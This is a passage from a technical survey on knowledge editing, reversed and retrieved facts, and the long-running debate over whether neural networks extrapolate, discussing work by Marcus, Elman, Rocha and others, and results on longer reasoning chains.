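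Newer editing methods haven't solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five of them on GPT-J. On average, the methods updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The best of the five, GLAME, updated 68.2% and disturbed 54.5%. GPT-J dates from 2021, so these figures are better evidence about the editing methods than about current models.

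Masked diffusion models have an advantage on reversed facts, so they might also do better on logical implications. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports implication scores of 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream, but these come from only nine and eight edited facts, respectively, too few to show whether they do.

Huang and colleagues' own method works out a set of related facts before it changes any weights, and then plans the changes to those facts together. *ChainEdit* also uses logical rules to find the implied changes. Both improve the ripple effects of an edit by writing out some of its consequences, much as Deductive Closure Training does.

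### A fact that some questions can't reach

A model can learn a fact during fine-tuning and still give a wrong answer about it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small language model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies had already trained on 1,000 other countries, one only on statements and the other on five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B".

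Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had trained on, the first scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new capitals made no difference. Even earlier practice with the wrong capitals raised the score to 64%, and earlier practice with currencies raised it to 90%.

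The difference lies in the network's internal activity just before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced the failing prompt's activity with activity from a prompt ending in "is", accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Shifting the activity during training, without changing the sentences, also let the model answer a form it had failed on.

These models were small, and training on the five forms raised accuracy on "X's capital is" only from 3.9% to 16.5%. A somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, could already answer 60% of the list-form prompts, presumably because its original training included similar ones.

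Every question in this experiment gives the country and asks for the capital, so the results don't show that the reversal curse is also a failure to retrieve a stored fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models still failed on reverse questions after practising such questions about 50,000 other people. Practice with a form of question helps a model use a connection it has learned, but it doesn't create the reverse connection.

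A fact can also fail to carry over from one language to another. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained very small transformers on invented facts in two artificial languages. The networks recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other. Facts carried over only if the network learned early in training to represent them in much the same way in both languages. It tended to represent the languages separately when they were easy to distinguish and when knowing the language helped it predict the answer, as it would if Spanish texts mentioned more Spanish cities. Making the answers equally common in both languages improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both.

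### Bringing old examples back into the prompt

Training on inferences means deciding in advance which ones will be useful. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues instead explore keeping the original examples and putting the relevant one back into the prompt when a question comes up. They compare this to experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food when hungry.

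One test used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an encoded message. An ordinary network could recite the definition from memory. It could also encode messages with those entries when the definition was in the prompt, but not when it had to rely on its weights. Retrieving the definition solved the problem, and retrieval worked equally well for the 200 missing facts in Simple Reversal.

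The networks had to learn how to use what they retrieved. Some training documents contained both a fact and its reverse, which gave the networks practice at using one part of a text to predict another. Without such documents, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on reversals, and without similar practice it was about 6% on the codebooks. The researchers also made sure the relevant example was always among those retrieved. A practical system would have to find it, which is difficult when the question and the example have few words in common.

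### What full closure would cost

None of these methods supplies the whole logical closure. A ranking of n items has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, while its closure contains all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 items, that is 999 neighbouring pairs and 499,500 pairs in all, or 500 times as many. At ten tokens per statement, the closure would take about five million tokens, which is very little for language-model training. The closures of a million such rankings would take five trillion tokens, more than Allen-Zhu used to train each of the models in the two-hop tests. Stating every pair in both directions and in ten wordings would multiply the token count by 20.

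Chains of different relations are harder to cover because they can keep getting longer, whereas the closure of a ranking is complete once it includes every pair. In Wang and colleagues' invented world, each extra hop multiplies the number of questions by 20, from 800,000 with two hops to 16 million with three and 320 million with four.

Keeping a written-out closure up to date also takes many edits. If the top item of 1,000 falls to the bottom, the list of neighbouring pairs loses one pair and gains another, but 999 pairs in the closure change direction.

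A thousand statements of the form "X is number 212" are enough to determine all 499,500 comparisons, as long as the model can look up two numbers and compare them. Small transformers can learn to do this with facts in their weights. This works only because a ranking can be summarised by one number per item. No similar method would shorten a list of people's mothers and birthplaces.

### Inference on demand, and its errors

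A system that works out implications only when asked avoids most of this burden. After an edit, it needs to replace only the stored fact, not everything that followed from it. But it has to find all the premises and repeat the reasoning for every question. For example, if the stored facts compare only neighbouring items in an ordered list of 1,000, the system needs all 999 comparisons to infer how the first item compares with the last, and it can't do so if one is missing.

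Akyürek and colleagues compared training on implications with MeLLo, which stores edits outside the model and looks them up. After 10 edits, the model trained on implications answered 41.7% of the multi-hop questions, while MeLLo answered 15.3%. After 1,000 edits, most of that advantage had gone, with scores of 15.4% and 11.4%.

Training a model on implications it generated also trains it on its mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 generated implications and contradictions by hand and found that 26 were invalid. Using the same model to filter them left 33, of which six were invalid. This lowered the error rate from 26% to 18% but removed 47 of the 74 valid statements. In the editing experiments, most of the generated statements were plausible, but only about a third strictly followed from the edit. For example, after an edit linking the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo,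 a sport popular in Finland, the model generated the statement that Billups was born in Finland.

When a model makes this mistake while answering a question, the error affects only that answer. If the model trains on the mistake, it can then infer that Billups speaks Finnish, and the next round of generated text may include that as a fact too.

Transitivity can make a single error far more damaging. Suppose 999 true statements rank 1,000 items by placing each item above the next, and one false statement places the last item above the first. The ranking is now a loop, so by transitivity every item outranks every other. The closure contains 999,000 statements, half of them false. The consistency check in Deductive Closure Training compares each seed only with the statements generated from it, so it could easily miss a loop that runs through 1,000 seeds. A program could find the loop by examining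 all the facts together, but it couldn't identify the false link from the loop alone.

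## The dispute over extrapolation

Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether neural networks can extrapolate, or give right answers beyond their training data, but they use the word for different tasks, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. One task is to go outside the range of the data, as when a network that has learned the squares of numbers up to 3 computes the square of 6. Another is to combine familiar parts in a new way, as when a network that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" must interpret "jump twice". A third is to handle a new item, as when a network that has learned about many pairs of siblings must answer a question about a person absent from its training data. A fourth is to follow a longer chain of facts, such as a chain of ten after training on chains of three.

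### Copying binary numbers

The best-known case against extrapolation to new items comes from Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*. Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0. The networks learned to copy them, but when given an odd number they still made the last digit 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

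Marcus (2003) gives a four-digit version in *Relations between Variables*. The network is trained to copy 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When then given 1111, people who have seen these examples answer 1111, but the network usually answers 1110.

The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard method of adjusting weights. It changes the weight from unit a to output unit j in proportion to

(error signal at j) × (activation of a).

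In training, the last input unit is always 0, so the weights from it never change. The last output unit's target is always 0, so it learns to stay off. The other output units learn to copy their digits, but their errors don't appear in the formula for updating the weights into the last one. When the input is 1111, the final 1 passes through weights that still have their random starting values, to an output unit that has learned to produce 0.

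Marcus defines the training space as all inputs in which each feature has a value it also had somewhere in training. Here it contains all eight even numbers, including the four left out of training, but none of the eight odd numbers. Networks of this kind can sometimes generalise within the training space, but Marcus argues that they can't extend a rule such as copying beyond it.

The answer 1110 is consistent with the training examples, which fit "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" equally well. Similarly, the neighbouring pairs of a ranking are consistent with many sets of results for the other pairs. Marcus accepts this and objects only that people generalise differently. Training the network on the last digit in another task doesn't help either. One network learned to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning 1110 into 0001, and to copy only the even ones, but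 it still couldn't copy 1111.

Marcus applies the argument to symmetry. Anyone who learns that Dweezil is Moon's sibling knows that Moon is Dweezil's sibling. In Hinton's family-tree network each person has a separate unit, so two new people would need new units, and what the network had learned about other siblings would not carry over. Hinton never tested this, but later results with other networks fit Marcus's prediction. Embedding models failed on a fifth family after training on four complete ones, and language models that learned facts in one order failed when tested in the reverse order. In each case, training on some people did not determine the parameters needed for others.

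### Changing how the items reach the network

The copying result depends on how the network represents its input. Suppose one input unit carries the whole number as its activation and connects to the output through a single weight w. Training on 2 and 4 sets w to 1, so the network also copies 7 correctly. Marcus replies that such a network can hardly avoid finding a rule like this, because it can only multiply its input by a constant. For the same reason, it could never learn a list of telephone numbers.

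In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman argues that giving every word its own unit is a modeller's choice. Real things share features, so a new thing is usually a new combination of familiar features. A network that fails on a feature that was absent from its training is like a cat reared without seeing horizontal stripes, whose visual system develops no neurons that respond to them.

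Elman also trained a network to predict the next word, using 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object. After 10,000 trials, the network predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talks to", because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as words like "girl". Marcus answers that this test was within the training space. Several words can correctly follow "talks to", but copying requires one particular answer.

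Shared features can also make answers ambiguous. In an example from Marcus, units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 represent Victoria, 1 and 3 represent Penny, and 2 and 4 represent Mike. A network asked for Penny's children should activate the units for Arthur and Victoria, but that turns on all four units, which could equally mean Penny and Mike. Current language models avoid this problem by producing names one after another. They also split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar pieces, in line with Elman's argument.

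Another reply is to use the same weights for every digit. A network that reads one digit at a time and has learned to copy a 1 in the third position can then copy it in the fourth. Marcus called this design an implementation of a symbolic rule, because an outside mechanism has to move along the number and apply the same operation to each digit.

But shared weights don't determine which operation the network learns, and they can support harder tasks than copying. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, trained very small recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to add three-digit numbers in bases 3 to 5. With the usual way of carrying, the networks were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and highly accurate on ten-digit ones. Presenting the digits in pairs from right to left, as in column addition,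 made the task easier. Every digit had appeared in training, so the result shows extrapolation to greater length but not to new items.

Networks with a separate memory can handle new items. Rocha and colleagues describe one, called ESBN, whose memory stores each item with a key. The part that learns rules receives only the keys and information about how well items match, so a rule such as "same or different" also applies to pictures the network has never seen. ESBN was nearly perfect on such tests, but they involved items shown together and did not require linking two items through an unnamed third.

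Attention lets transformers do something similar by comparing and copying items in the prompt. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) formalises the tests as templates. A network learns to tell pairs like AA from pairs like AB, then must do so with symbols absent from training. Large language models bind new names well in at least one simple case. GPT-3 could reverse a fact about an invented celebrity when the fact was in the prompt.

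### Outside the convex hull

In a separate argument, "extrapolation" means making predictions for points outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. For points on a line, it runs from the smallest to the largest. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in data with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside this hull. If so, networks that do well on such data can't be doing it by interpolation.

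For example, with 99 random training points, a new point has a 2% chance of being the smallest or largest on any one coordinate. With 100 independent coordinates, the chance that it stays within the range of the data on all of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 500, it is about 0.004%. The chance of falling inside the hull is even lower, because the hull is only part of the box formed by those ranges. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features per image, though the test images are only a limited distance outside the hull.

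Extrapolation in this sense doesn't show that networks extend rules to new cases, because cases that should be easy for a network and cases that should be impossible can both lie outside the hull. In the binary example, each four-digit number is a corner of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Every number left out of training is therefore outside the hull, including 0110, which is inside the training space, and 1111, which is not. The same is true of every held-out pair in a ranking if each item has its own unit. Balestriero and colleagues themselves take their result as a challenge to using this definition to predict generalisation.

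### When the architecture matches the task

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units quickly become linear as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. These networks can extrapolate a straight line beyond the range of the data, but not most curves.

Rocha and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6, this line gives 27 instead of the correct 36. A network trained on |x|, whose graph is two straight lines, extrapolates with almost no error.

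Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which have had some success at extrapolating on more complex tasks. Their structure can help, for example, in finding the shortest distance to a town. For each neighbouring town, the network adds the distance to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, then takes the smallest total. If the architecture takes the minimum and repeats the step, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. The network can then handle longer roads and larger maps than those in its training data. The design of Mohsenvand's kinship layer matched its task in a similar way.

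Architecture can matter more than the amount of data. Rocha and colleagues cite a study of 20,910 models by Delétang and colleagues, in which the type of architecture predicted whether a model generalised outside its training distribution. Some models never did, despite having enough capacity and extensive data and training.

### Does extrapolation require an exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues propose that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. An approximation isn't enough, however accurately it fits the training data. This criterion applies when the system answers, not while it learns. A program can use gradient descent to search for a logical rule and still meet the criterion if it then answers by running that rule.

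In one experiment, researchers generated data from sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and tested at distances up to 4. A search through formulas recovered the right one. A group of neural networks had average errors above 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. Because the function repeats, the training data and the rule together determined the answers at 56% of the distant test points, so distance from the data didn't make an answer impossible to work out. But the search also needed the right assumption. The researchers had included sine among the operations it could use, and without sine it returned a wrong formula.

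The criterion fits the failure of embedding models on a new family, but ranking networks are harder to classify. Suppose the ideal ranks of four items are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and a network learns 1.6, 0.4, −0.5 and −1.4. The learned ranks are fitted approximations, but they give the right answer for all six comparisons. The network therefore represents the order exactly, and its classification depends on whether the order or the ideal ranks count as the structure.

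Rocha and colleagues also argue that approximate steps fail in long chains because their errors compound. But their formula shows that this depends on whether each step amplifies or shrinks the error it receives. If each step doubles that error and adds 0.0001, the total can reach about 105 after 20 steps. If each step halves the error and adds the same amount, the total stays below 0.0002 however long the chain is. A network can remove small errors by replacing each intermediate result with the nearest known digit or name, much as Fu and colleagues did with the bridge entity in a looped network.

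Exactness seems to be one good way to extrapolate, but it hasn't been proven to be the only one. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion isn't a theorem. They would consider it refuted if a fitted network stayed exactly right on new inputs chosen to make it fail, for a task that isn't made of straight lines. The addition networks don't refute it, since their accuracy was lower at ten digits than at six. No finite set of tests could establish exactness on every input, so a refutation would probably need a proof about a trained network.

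### Longer chains than any in training

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether writing out steps helps a network follow longer chains. In their simplest task, items form several separate lines, and the network must judge whether a chain leads from one item to another. They trained one-layer transformers on pairs up to a set distance apart and tested them on pairs further apart. Some networks answered directly. Others first listed the rest of the line containing the second item, so they only had to check whether the first item was on the list.

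With lines of 30 items, doubling the number of lines cut the accuracy of direct answers on distant pairs to roughly a quarter, while networks that wrote out the list stayed accurate. But long lines were harder for them to learn. Doubling a network's width let it learn lines twice as long when it answered directly, but only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote out the list, because the relevant item is harder to pick out of a longer list.

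This is a weaker test of transitivity than it seems. Tong and colleagues left reversed pairs, such as C before A, for later work, so whenever the right answer was "no", the two items came from different lines. A network could therefore get everything right by learning which items share a line, an equivalence relation, and ignoring their order.

The researchers found a similar pattern in PITA, their dataset of more than 23 million logical statements with formal proofs. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then asked whether statements with longer proofs were true. On broad, varied sets with fairly short proofs, models that wrote a proof first usually did better. On narrow sets, models that answered directly did better. The gap reached 50 percentage points on problems based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than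 holes, some hole must contain at least two), which can have extremely long proofs.

The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but they often didn't finish the deepest problems. Lake and Baroni's networks had also lost accuracy on long commands, partly because they stopped at the wrong point. A yes-or-no answer can be right without a proof, so the higher score of the models that answered directly doesn't show that they carried out the longer deduction.

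Tong and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed proofs, whereas many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce their own steps. The closest evidence from such models comes from GPT-5.4, whose accuracy on CLUTRR's kinship stories fell with length roughly as expected from a constant error rate of 7% per step. At that rate, a model gets about half of ten-step problems right. Cutting the error rate to 0.7% would give it the same accuracy on problems of about 100 steps. Solving much longer problems may therefore require more reliable steps rather than a new method.

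The limit is lower when models don't write out their steps, and even GPT-6 Astra managed only about four or five hops. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the chains in these models' training were, so the results show how long a chain the models can handle, but not how far that exceeds their training.

### Predictions that failed

The sceptics can often predict a failure from a network's design. If no training example changes the weights that a question depends on, more examples of the same kind won't help, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with reversed facts. Many of the successes also depend on structure that a person supplied, such as a memory, shared weights or a loop.

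But Marcus also argued that only a system with built-in machinery for manipulating symbols could extend such rules to arbitrary new items. Transformers have no built-in rule for siblings or rankings, yet they can apply many relations to invented names in a prompt. A sceptic can reply that attention is the machinery Marcus had in mind. That reply defends his claim but weakens the view of Rocha and colleagues that a designer must give every new domain its own structure, because researchers built attention once and training adapted it to kinship, rankings and arbitrary lookup tables.

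The optimists' best argument is that the structure that helps networks extrapolate is often simple and general, and training can supply the rest. For example, a looped transformer has no built-in facts about mothers or birthplaces, but running the same layers twice let it chain facts that an ordinary network of the same depth could not.

Larger models and more data left accuracy on reversed facts near zero, although optimists had expected scale alone to close the gaps. They had also expected written reasoning to help most on problems that need many steps, and it did not, at least for the models trained on fixed proofs. Representing items by shared features, as Elman recommended, can make inference harder. Wang and Sun's transformers could no longer infer reversed facts once people's names were built from shared tokens. Those tokens were arbitrary, though, and Elman had in mind features that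 similar things really share.
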